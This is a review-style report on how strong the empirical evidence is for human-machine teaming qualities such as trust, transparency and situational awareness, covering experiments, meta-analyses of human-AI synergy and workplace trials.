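# Which human-machine teaming qualities have strong empirical support and which are thinly evidenced

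## What human-machine teaming means and how the evidence is graded

In human-machine teaming, at least one person and one partly autonomous machine work together toward a common goal and depend on each other to reach it. The machine can be a robot, a vehicle or a program that proposes plans. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study such teams under names that include human-AI, human-autonomy and human-agent teaming. Designers, armed forces and regulators have listed qualities that a good team should have, such as trust and transparency. The experimental evidence is much stronger for some of these qualities than for others.

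In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a planning agent. For each mission, the agent recommended a best plan and a runner-up, and the participant gave the orders. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, which differed in how much the agent revealed about itself. In each block, the agent was wrong on three of the eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

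Most of the qualities on published lists matter even in this small team. Trust is the operator's attitude that the agent will help achieve the goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is actually following the agent's advice. The team needs appropriate reliance, which means following the agent in the five missions where it is right and overriding it in the other three. This is easier when trust matches the agent's real ability. Transparency means showing the operator what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next. Situational awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is coming, and it becomes shared when all members hold the same picture of the things they all need to know. A shared mental model is more lasting common knowledge of the task, the equipment and one another. Feedback use means that the agent plans differently next time after the operator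 corrects it. Adjustable autonomy means that the operator can take over one vehicle by hand and later give it back.

### Automation, agents and teams

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) distinguish automation from autonomy in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Definitions, Debates, and Directions*. Automation carries out a narrow, well-defined task within limits its designers set in advance. An autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions and can adapt to situations it wasn't designed for. Lyons and colleagues admit that the boundary "lies in the eye of the human beholder", since both kinds of machine run on algorithms. Their example is a pilot who sets an autopilot's heading much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases, but the pilot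 can easily verify what the autopilot does and has to trust that the drone will help when needed.

The most influential definition of a human-machine team comes from the psychologist Thomas O'Neill and colleagues, who gathered 76 empirical studies for *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* (2020). A study qualified if people worked interdependently toward a common goal with at least one autonomous agent that had some self-directed behaviour and its own role. O'Neill's fuller definition, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, adds a psychological condition. People must recognise the agent, a computer-based entity, as occupying a distinct role on the team, and all members, human or machine, must regard one another as team members.

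Interdependence means that one member's results depend on what another does. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) borrow four degrees of interdependence from the psychology of human teams. Under pooled interdependence, members add separate contributions without interacting, like two drones that photograph different streets. Under sequential interdependence, one member must wait for another, as when the operator cannot send a vehicle until the agent has produced a plan. Under reciprocal interdependence, members interact back and forth, two at a time, and under intensive interdependence, they all interact at once. Each successive degree requires more coordination. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* also distinguishes dependencies that a joint task requires from optional ones that members may take up when an opportunity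 arises.

A dyad, one person working with one machine, is the smallest team. Researchers mostly study dyads, doing so in 34 of the 53 experimental papers that Hughes and Habli reviewed.

Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, criticise O'Neill's review for emphasising technological capability at the expense of the mutual support that makes a team. Their own definition requires trust, shared situational awareness and shared mental models. This may be a fair description of an ideal, but it makes the ideal hard to test. If a pair without trust is not a team, no experiment can show whether teams do better with trust. The plainer definition, which requires only interdependent work toward a common goal, allows that test.

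### Why a decision aid and a teammate are hard to tell apart

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students a task much like the operator's in Mercado's experiment. The students chose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each mission, with advice from a program called the Recommender. They could agree with its Plan A or switch to Plan B. Tatasciore and colleagues treated Mercado's study as earlier work on the same kind of task, but they called their arrangement a decision aid, whereas Mercado and colleagues called theirs human-agent teaming.

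This overlap is common. In 18 of the 54 studies that Hughes and Habli analysed (one paper contained two), the person accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and made the final decision. Hughes and Habli doubt that existing definitions could classify such cases, because it is unclear what it means to share a goal with an AI. O'Neill's recognition condition does not settle the matter either, because, as O'Neill concedes, the studies did not always establish whether participants saw the agent as a team member.

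Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by the question. RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?*, an article from a German research centre about a conference paper of November 2026, separates what a system does, what role it ought to have, and how people experience it. The answers can differ, since an assistant that chats naturally and volunteers suggestions may feel like a colleague but have no authority or responsibility. What the machine does is the most useful guide for weighing evidence. An experiment on accepting or rejecting advice is good evidence about pairs in which a machine advises a person, whatever its title calls the machine, but much weaker evidence about a crew of five. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the word "team" tends to blur this distinction.

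### Two links that need separate evidence

Suppose a designer adds a panel that explains the agent's reasoning, and operators then report more trust. This is evidence for a production link, in which a design measure or a training course creates the quality, in this case trust. Testing whether the operators now choose better plans would address the performance link, which is the effect of the quality on what person and machine achieve together.

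A made-up case shows how an operator's trust can rise without improving accuracy. An agent gives right advice in 75 of 100 missions. With the old display, the operator accepts 60 of the 75 right recommendations and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. That makes 75 correct choices, 60 by agreeing and 15 by overriding. With the new panel, the operator trusts the agent more and accepts 68 of the right recommendations, but also 18 of the wrong ones. Agreement rises from 70 missions to 86, but the operator still makes 75 correct choices, 68 by agreeing and 7 by overriding.

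Real displays have done both better and worse than this. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, a fuller display raised students' trust and helped them use the advice more accurately. But Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier study, by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. The source of the trust may matter too. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* cites an experiment with a simulated drone swarm in which trust based on the machine's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on its transparency led to more correct rejections.

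Some studies measure only how a design affects the operator's impressions. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports average workload, the spread of workload, and ratings of trust and communication from a simulated drone triage task, but not whether participants triaged casualties correctly. Participants reported lower workload with the AI's help, and their mean trust rating was a high 4.64. They rated trust only in the AI-assisted condition, so there is no second display to compare against and it remains unclear whether the design produced that trust.

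The performance link is harder to establish, even with better measurement, because an experimenter can randomly assign displays to operators but not levels of trust. In Mercado's experiment, performance and trust both rose with transparency. Trust may have improved the operators' choices, or the extra information may have let them work out the better plan for themselves, with trust rising but not affecting those choices. To separate these explanations, a study has to test the intermediate step, called a mediator, and O'Neill lists such tests among the field's main gaps. Of the 76 studies in the review, 70 measured performance, 24 trust, 23 situational awareness and only 6 shared mental models. Measuring two of these in one study helps, but does not show that one caused the other.

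### Reading the experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants to conditions at random, so the groups differ only by chance and in what is being tested. Tatasciore and colleagues randomly assigned 67 students to see how confident the Recommender was in each piece of advice, and 64 to work without that information. Seeing the confidence information made no overall difference. Every student also did 100 missions with the sparse display and 100 with the fuller one, which allowed each student's results to be compared across the two displays.

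A correlation shows only that two things vary together. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a meta-analysis by the engineer Mica Endsley that found 47 studies in which situational awareness predicted performance. But experience may make a pilot both notice more and fly better, in which case improving a novice's awareness might not close the gap. The count also leaves out any studies in which awareness did not predict performance.

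Studies use different yardsticks (seconds, percentages, rating scales), so researchers convert results to a standardised effect size. The commonest is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores:

d = (average with the measure − average without it) / standard deviation

If operators choose correctly in 74% of missions with a new display and 70% with the old one, and operators typically differ from one another by 10 percentage points, then d = (74 − 70)/10 = 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of the people using the new display would beat the average user of the old one, compared with 50% if the display had no effect. When each person tries both displays, researchers often divide by the spread of the individual changes instead, so those values can't be compared directly with values calculated the first way.

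*Adaptable Automation Transparency* uses a real effect of about this size, d = 0.43, taken from the same team's earlier experiments on transparency and accuracy, and calls it small to medium. The paper calculates that a 95% chance of detecting the effect required 73 participants. Many studies of skilled operators have far fewer, and with half a dozen people, random variation can easily hide an effect of this size or make it look far larger than it is.

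A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones, and measures how much the results differ. It cannot correct a flaw that all the studies share.

An easily overlooked flaw in some experiments is that the "machine" is a hidden person, while participants believe they are dealing with software. This Wizard of Oz method lets researchers study a teammate that nobody can build yet. The results show how people respond to something they take for a machine, but not whether a real machine could sustain that performance or what would happen when it failed in ways a human actor would not think of.

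### Workload and situational awareness

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Workload matters here because a teaming quality may demand more attention than its benefits justify. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites simulated surveillance missions in which one operator controlled four vehicles. Workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission and performance suffered, especially when the operator had to communicate. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, added transparency did not raise workload or slow responses. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, likewise predicts that transparency can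 bring benefits without adding mental workload if the display is well designed.

The standard account of situational awareness is Endsley's, and the National Academies adopt it. It has three levels:

- Level 1 is perception. The operator sees that one drone's battery is at 20%.
- Level 2 is comprehension, such as realising that 20% is too little to finish the route and fly home.
- Level 3 is projection: in four minutes the drone will turn back, and the north side of the building will go uninspected.

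The National Academies also distinguish between team and shared situational awareness. Team situational awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness their own job requires. Shared situational awareness covers only what several members need to know and should agree on, so a team can work well without everyone knowing everything.

Two measures of situation awareness come up repeatedly. In SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers freeze a simulation without warning, question the operator about its current state, and score the answers against the truth. In SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate their own understanding and the demands on their attention after the task. SART is a weaker test of awareness because people who have missed something important do not usually know that they have.

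Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, used SAGAT to test six professional drone pilots as they supervised simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset. The pilots maintained situation awareness with 5 to 10 drones, but with more than that they mostly waited for alerts and reacted. Testing professionals strengthens the evidence, but six is a small sample, and much of the field faces the same trade-off between professional participants and sample size.

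### Four grades

The ratings in the following sections use a four-grade scale devised for this report. Each quality gets one grade for its production link and another for its performance link.

| Grade | What the evidence looks like |
|---|---|
| Strong | Several independent experiments, or a meta-analysis of them, agree, and some of the participants were trained operators |
| Conditional | Results agree only under conditions that one can name, such as a reliable machine or a particular kind of task |
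| Thin | Studies are few, small or correlational, or the evidence comes from teams made up only of people |
| Untested | No suitable study turned up |

Even a clean experiment such as Mercado's would be graded no higher than "thin" on its own. A "strong" grade means confidence that an effect exists, though the effect may be small. The requirement for trained operators is the hardest to meet. O'Neill described the research in the review as all laboratory work, in which student teams assembled for the study performed simulated, low-stakes tasks.

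## Who and what the experiments have studied

Researchers can combine the results of many experiments only if the experiments are about the same thing, and in human-machine teaming this is hard to establish. In the University of Michigan's *A common language to describe and assess human agent teams* (2025), the engineer Xi Jessie Yang says the lack of a comprehensive review has made synthesis "very difficult" and held the field back. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, describes the research as fragmented, with many studies covering only one phase of a team's development or a single problem such as trust.

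### What full reading changes

Shi and colleagues examined how many papers on human-AI teaming and collaboration report on people working with an AI in an arrangement that a reader could reconstruct. They collected 419 records and chose 86 papers to read in full. Judging by titles and abstracts, 74 of the 86 seemed to meet this standard for core evidence. After full reading, they removed 36 of the 74 from the core set. Of these, 16 were useful mainly for explaining ideas (some described future scenarios, or designs without any observed teamwork), 12 were reviews or theory, and 8 did not make clear who was working with whom. They also added four papers that had looked marginal, which brought the core set to 42.

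The terms a paper used for its outcomes did not reliably show whether it had studied a dyad or a larger team. The audit found 27 papers on dyads and 23 on teams of several people working as peers. Team-level terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" described the outcomes in 14 of the dyad papers and 20 of the papers on larger teams. A search for team outcomes would therefore return both kinds, although a dyad has no second person to coordinate with.

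Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the machine's output. Most of the others said that the AI was visible without saying to whom. Who sees the output matters because a group can discuss and challenge advice on a shared screen, while advice on a private screen can sway only the person reading it.

Shi and colleagues also checked whether language models could sort the papers without reading them in full. They ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol twice each. All four runs gave the same screening label to 53 papers, but 17 of those labels (32%) differed from the ones assigned after full reading. The models had abstracts for only 40 of the 86 papers, so the test partly measured how well they could sort papers by title.

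The audit's own numbers should be read with some caution. Shi and colleagues deliberately picked papers from areas where mistaken comparisons were most likely to matter, so 36 out of 74 is not an estimate for the whole field. Only 24 of the 86 papers had more than one coder. Before a lead researcher settled the labels, one pair of coders agreed on the human arrangement, the audit's central category, in 9 of 16 papers and another pair in 7 of 15, even though the coders were trained and had the full text. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but this hardly suggests that pooling these studies is safer than the audit implies. The count of team-level terms is also weak because a keyword rule assigned them, so a paper could qualify by mentioning coordination without measuring it.

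### Endoscopists and an intensive-care team

Two hospital studies in the audit illustrate the problem. In the first, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues asked 21 endoscopists to diagnose bowel growths from 504 short videos of real colonoscopies. Each doctor judged all the videos twice, at least two weeks apart. In the first session the AI only drew a box around the growth, and in the second it also offered a diagnosis. The doctors' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

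The second study, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues' *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness* (2023), examined transactive memory, a team's knowledge of who knows what. It had 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses, in 45 teams of four, treat a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that continuously adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, which is close to automation in the earlier distinction between automation and autonomy. All participants had worked with it for at least six months. Observers recorded when someone consulted the ventilator's data, asked a colleague for information, proposed a diagnosis or voiced a doubt, and analysed which behaviour tended to follow which.

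In the better-performing teams, new diagnostic ideas and voiced doubts followed a look at the ventilator's data more often than chance would predict. In the weaker teams, neither pattern reached the study's threshold for statistical significance. The better teams did not consult the ventilator significantly more often than the weaker ones. In both groups, new ideas followed a question to a colleague less often than chance would predict.

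Neither study shows that AI improves clinical teamwork. The endoscopy study compared doctors with and without AI advice, but each doctor worked without human colleagues. The intensive-care study observed coordination among people, but every team had the ventilator, so there was no comparison group. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes. The data may have prompted people to speak up, or stronger teams may know better how to use data.

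Trust is open to the same confusion. Shi and colleagues note that a paper on trust may be about people's trust in the AI, their human colleagues, the team as a whole or the organisation that deploys the system. They recommend pooling findings only when the relation between the people, the process at work and the level of the outcome all match. To make this possible, they want papers to report who can override the machine, who is expected to know what, how long the people work together, who sees the output, and what is at stake.

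### Five types of team

Hughes and Habli addressed the same difficulty by sorting the experiments according to four traits of the team: how interdependent its members were, whether they could swap roles, who led, and how information flowed. Five combinations of these traits each appeared in at least three studies, and together they cover 42 of the 54 studies.

| Team type | Studies | Members | How they work | Example |
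|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | They take turns in different roles, and the person decides | Classifying pictures of objects and dog breeds with an AI's suggestions |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | All interact at once, in different roles, and share leadership | A pilot, a photographer and an AI navigator on a reconnaissance flight |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | They go back and forth in different roles, with one in charge | Preparing orders in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where each controls different steps |
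| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | They go back and forth in the same role and share leadership | Scoring goals together in the car-football game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | All interact at once, in the same role, and share leadership | Three or four people and an AI agreeing on quiz answers |

Hughes and Habli argue that a lesson about shared leadership from *Rocket League* would be hard to transfer to an AI assistant, where one member is always in charge. Some qualities also mean different things in different types. In the picture task, appropriate reliance means accepting right labels and overriding wrong ones, which researchers can count. In *Rocket League*, researchers would have to judge whether a player was right to leave the ball to the AI. But Hughes and Habli compared set-ups, not results, so some findings may still hold across all five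 types.

Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict definition of a team, in which the AI must have unique capabilities and people must see it as a teammate, would exclude 25 of the 54 studies. It would exclude the 18 AI-assistant studies because the AI looks like a tool, and the 7 equanimity studies because person and machine do the same job. The sorting is also limited because one author did the coding, using categories made for human teams, and the search covered only papers with "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords.

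The choice of search term seems to affect what kind of research a reviewer finds. Among the studies Hughes and Habli collected, games were the most common application (10), followed by classification (8), while aviation, military and space together made up 7. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 articles published from 2004 to 2021 under the older "human-agent" label, found that more than half of the 68 empirical ones concerned the military. It also found 28 different measures of team performance and no standard way of evaluating a team, so two papers may both report better "performance" when one measured mission success and the other measured participants' impressions.

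### Where researchers have put their attention

In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025 and classified each by the main aspect it studied. Performance was the most common, with 24 studies, followed by trust with 15, explainability and transparency with 13, and decision-making with 11. Team processes and people's perceptions of the AI had 10 each, communication and autonomy had 8 each, and ethics had 5.

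These figures measure researchers' interest, not the strength of the evidence. Fifteen studies of trust could all be small or contradict one another. Kargarnovin and colleagues chose a systematic review partly because that format includes an assessment of study quality, but they did not formally appraise the studies because the designs seemed too varied for one scoring instrument. They relied instead on peer review, the involvement of human participants and relevance to the topic. A careful randomised experiment therefore counts the same as a weak one in these figures.

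The categories are also broader than their names suggest. "Performance" includes perceived effectiveness, so a study can be counted there without an objective result. "Trust" includes studies that measured only reliance, although people may rely on a machine they distrust if they have no time to check it. Feedback is counted under communication, and shared mental models under team processes, so neither has its own count. Each study is counted only under its main aspect, so some studies outside the 24 listed under performance also measured it. O'Neill's review counted every study that measured performance, and nearly all of the studies it covered did.

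Kargarnovin and colleagues see a shift since 2020 towards applied and higher-stakes settings. In their review, 12% of studies concern aviation, the military and defence, 11% emergency response and 9% healthcare, compared with 19% for gaming. But the review classifies studies by their task setting or intended use, and the intended use can be far more serious than what participants do. In one study that Hughes and Habli list under disaster response, participants rescued survivors in the video game *Minecraft*.

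### Students, games, short sessions and simulated machines

Students are usually new to both the task and the machine, and experience can change how much a machine helps. In the endoscopy experiment, the odds of a correct diagnosis (correct answers per wrong one) rose by 61% among the less experienced doctors but only 15% among the experts, who had less room to improve. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions* (2026) also describes smaller or inconsistent gains among experts, for a different examination. An experiment on students, like Tatasciore's on transparency, may therefore overstate how much the same advice would help professionals.

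Professionals may also use advice differently. The expert endoscopists were more likely than the others to accept the AI's advice when it wrongly identified a growth as an adenoma, which can become cancerous. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that experts would rather raise a false alarm than miss a dangerous growth. Students who will never treat patients have little reason to share that preference.

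Games have a fixed goal and an exact score, which makes performance easy to measure. But losing does no harm, and players seldom have to decide what the goal should be, as a commander or a doctor often must. Medical experiments can also fail to measure whether patients benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography* describes studies in which AI raised diagnostic accuracy, but none that tested whether its advice led to better or safer treatment.

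Short experiments miss effects that develop slowly. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* cites evidence from several hospitals on doctors who had used AI continuously and then worked without it. Their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. This is an association, and something else that changed over the same period may explain it. But if using AI did erode the doctors' skill, an experiment lasting an afternoon would have measured the benefit of the AI's help without detecting this loss.

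Another problem is that experimenters decide how simulated machines fail. Bienefeld and colleagues note that earlier research on larger teams mainly used people pretending to be an AI. Scripted software fails more predictably than real systems do. The agent in Mercado's experiment always went wrong for the same kind of reason, so an operator could learn what to check. The commercial system in the endoscopy experiment made unscripted errors. It was right about 85% of the time when it gave a diagnosis, and doctors had to guess its confidence from signs such as how steadily a label stayed on the screen.

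### The case for controlled experiments

The artificial conditions that limit generality also let experiments identify causes, because researchers can vary a machine's authority in ways that a hospital could not with real patients. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant supervised four agents that were searching for targets. The experimenters varied how much the agents did, from only detecting objects to identifying them and acting unless the participant vetoed the decision. Every participant worked at all four levels of autonomy, in an order that rotated from person to person. Differences between the levels therefore cannot come from differences between people, and practice should affect all the levels about equally.

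Even a realistic experiment is harder to interpret when it gives up part of this control. Reverberi and colleagues used practising doctors, real videos and a real machine, but every doctor completed the session without diagnostic advice before the session with it. Some of the improvement in the second session may have come from practice rather than the advice, although the doctors received no feedback on their answers. Rotating the order, as *Teammates Instead of Tools* did, would have separated the two effects.

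A student experiment can be good evidence that a display or a division of control has an effect but poor evidence of how large the effect would be in a cockpit or a hospital. Even the pattern of errors can differ, as it did with the expert endoscopists. Researchers can find out how much results differ by repeating the same comparison with other people, tasks and machines, and a controlled experiment is much easier to repeat than a study of one hospital's teams. More student experiments on the same game would reduce the statistical uncertainty about students playing that game but reveal little about anyone else.

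## Whether people and machines do better together than apart

Designers want teaming qualities to improve joint performance, which is what the person and machine achieve together. To judge a joint score, one has to know what each partner could do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use two comparisons. Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than either partner alone. If H, AI and HAI are the scores of the person, the machine and the pair, then:

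augmentation: HAI > H

synergy: HAI > max(H, AI)

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that gives an example of each. Participants did two sorting tasks with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

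The AI's help raised accuracy by 14 points on the review task and 9 points on the bird task, so both show augmentation. Only the bird task shows synergy, because participants would have scored higher on the review task by accepting every AI suggestion.

A teaming quality can improve joint performance without producing synergy. If a better display raised the hotel-review score from 69% to 72%, that would be evidence linking the display to better team performance, even though the AI alone would still do better. Synergy matters when deciding whether to form a team at all. Where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the task to a machine, augmentation may be the more useful measure.

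### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes. The meta-analysis reports these as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

The average for synergy was g = −0.23, meaning that pairs on average did somewhat worse than the better partner would have done alone. The 95% interval (the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) was −0.39 to −0.07. The average for augmentation was g = 0.64, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, about 74% of people with AI help would beat the average person without it.

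The synergy result is fairly robust. The average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single effect size, experiment or paper was left out, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of publication bias. They did find signs of it for augmentation, where less precise results tended to be more favourable. Some disappointing results may have gone unpublished, so the augmentation estimate of 0.64 could be too high.

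However, the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2% of the variation in the synergy results. In 140 of 315 results on accuracy in decision tasks, the pair beat the better partner working alone.

### Who is better alone

Much of the variation depends on which partner is better alone. Average synergy was −0.54 when the AI was better and +0.46 when the person was.

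Part of this reversal follows from the definitions. When the person is the stronger partner, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison, because both measure the pair against the person. AI help improved people's performance whichever partner was stronger, and by more when it was the AI (0.74 against 0.40), but that larger improvement was usually still too small to bring the pair up to the AI's own level. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Someone who just accepts or rejects the AI's advice can score below the AI only if they reject good advice more often than bad.

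Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the experiment on birds and hotel reviews, which used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for both tasks. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on 95% of the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). The pairs scored 90% and 69%, so they came much closer to that limit on the birds. But most of the room for improvement on the reviews was out of reach in practice, because a person who is right 55% of the time on a two-way choice barely beats chance and has little basis for correcting the AI.

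In the mathematical model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a person who gives the AI's evidence the right weight always does at least as well as the better of the two would alone. The pair does better than either alone unless the AI's evidence already contains everything the person knows. The workers in the paper's data gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, but its help still raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points.

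### Deciding, creating and dividing the work

Synergy also differed by type of task, averaging −0.27 for decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number, and +0.19 for creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the meta-analysis, gives diagnosing medical cases and forecasting demand as examples of decision tasks, and summarising social media posts as an example of a creation task.

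The difference between the two averages is statistically significant, but the creation average is based on only 34 results, and its confidence interval is −0.09 to 0.48. The press release therefore overstates the evidence when it describes creative collaborations as often better than the best of humans or AI alone. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that pairs lose less when creating than when deciding, and may gain when creating.

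Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because creative work has parts that suit each partner. An illustration needs an idea, which a person may supply, and then a lot of routine detail. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer.

Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and two of them produced synergy. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. This combination was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI kept the images it expected to classify more confidently than a person would and passed on the rest. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, summaries that an AI drafted and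 people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, while those people wrote without AI scored 5.8. The average synergy across the three was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing the work is promising but has little evidence behind it.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Vaccaro and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in average synergy between experiments where the AI explained its advice and those where it did not (−0.25 versus −0.21), or between experiments with and without a display of the AI's confidence (−0.12 versus −0.29). Many designers hope these features will make an AI a better partner, but Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give them less attention.

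That advice goes further than the comparison supports. Experiments with explanations also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and machines. If researchers tend to add explanations where advice is hardest to judge, the difficulty of those tasks could hide a real benefit. The comparison also groups all kinds of explanation together, so the effects of good and bad ones may cancel out. A difference that isn't significant may still be real. Synergy was 0.17 higher with confidence displays, and the intervals are wide enough to include either a useful benefit or none. Randomised experiments are much better evidence on this question.

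The same caution applies to the significant results, since experiments were not randomly assigned to involve deciding or creating. It also applies to a reply to the meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analysed the same 74 papers. Most of the studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence of higher synergy in the studies that did tell them. The complaint that many participants had little chance to learn when to trust the machine is fair, but the re-analysis cannot establish how much difference that made.

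### What the reviewers objected to

*Nature Human Behaviour* published the reviewers' comments and the replies as *Peer Review Information*. The first version of the paper covered only 25 studies and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3. After the reviews, Vaccaro and colleagues dropped the experiments and expanded the meta-analysis.

One reviewer argued that average performance is the wrong measure for high-stakes work, where people supervise machines mainly to catch rare, serious errors. In a made-up example, an AI handles 1,000 cases and makes 10 errors, two of them fatal. A human supervisor catches both fatal errors but wrongly overrides the AI in 15 routine cases. The team's accuracy is 97.7%, lower than the AI's 99.0% alone, although the supervisor has saved two lives.

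Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point was important and recommended that future studies weight errors by their severity. They also noted that augmentation is a suitable measure where full automation is unacceptable. But a pooled average of mostly ordinary accuracy scores cannot show whether supervisors prevent rare disasters, because someone can be more accurate with AI help and still miss one.

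Another reviewer disliked "weak synergy", the original term for augmentation, because it would apply equally to a person using Google or PowerPoint, so Vaccaro and colleagues changed the name. Augmentation is a low standard, because almost any helpful software meets it.

### Whether the pattern holds for stronger machines

The machines in these experiments are now old. Some were simple statistical models, and 65 of the 370 results came from Wizard of Oz studies. The losses also seemed to be shrinking. Average synergy was −0.56 in papers from 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

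The losses persist with newer machines. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, such as language models and image generators, with almost entirely different studies. The October 2026 version combines 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Average augmentation was 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Average synergy was −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18, and was −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The intervals in the two meta-analyses overlap, so there is no good evidence that the losses have grown.

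Fewer than one in ten of the new effect sizes (171) came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. Most of this literature can therefore show that AI helps people, but not that adding people improves on AI alone. Dividing the work was again associated with higher synergy. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation, unlike in the earlier meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

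AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*. Humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

Access to a strong AI does not always improve people's performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors using it had access to far better answers than they gave.

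*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) helps explain why synergy is hard to reach with a strong machine. On 1,886 test items covering knowledge, reasoning over long texts and the detection of deception, the model GPT-5-mini outscored non-expert people by about 19 percentage points. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have added only 8.9 points to the AI's score. Simply combining the two sets of judgements added 0.4 points. Experts might have more to contribute, but where person and machine both attempt the whole task, the share of items that only the person gets right tends to shrink as the machine improves.

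### Trials with language models at work

*AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed studies, and peer review takes time. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ran in mid-2024 with GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing which group had written them.

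| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

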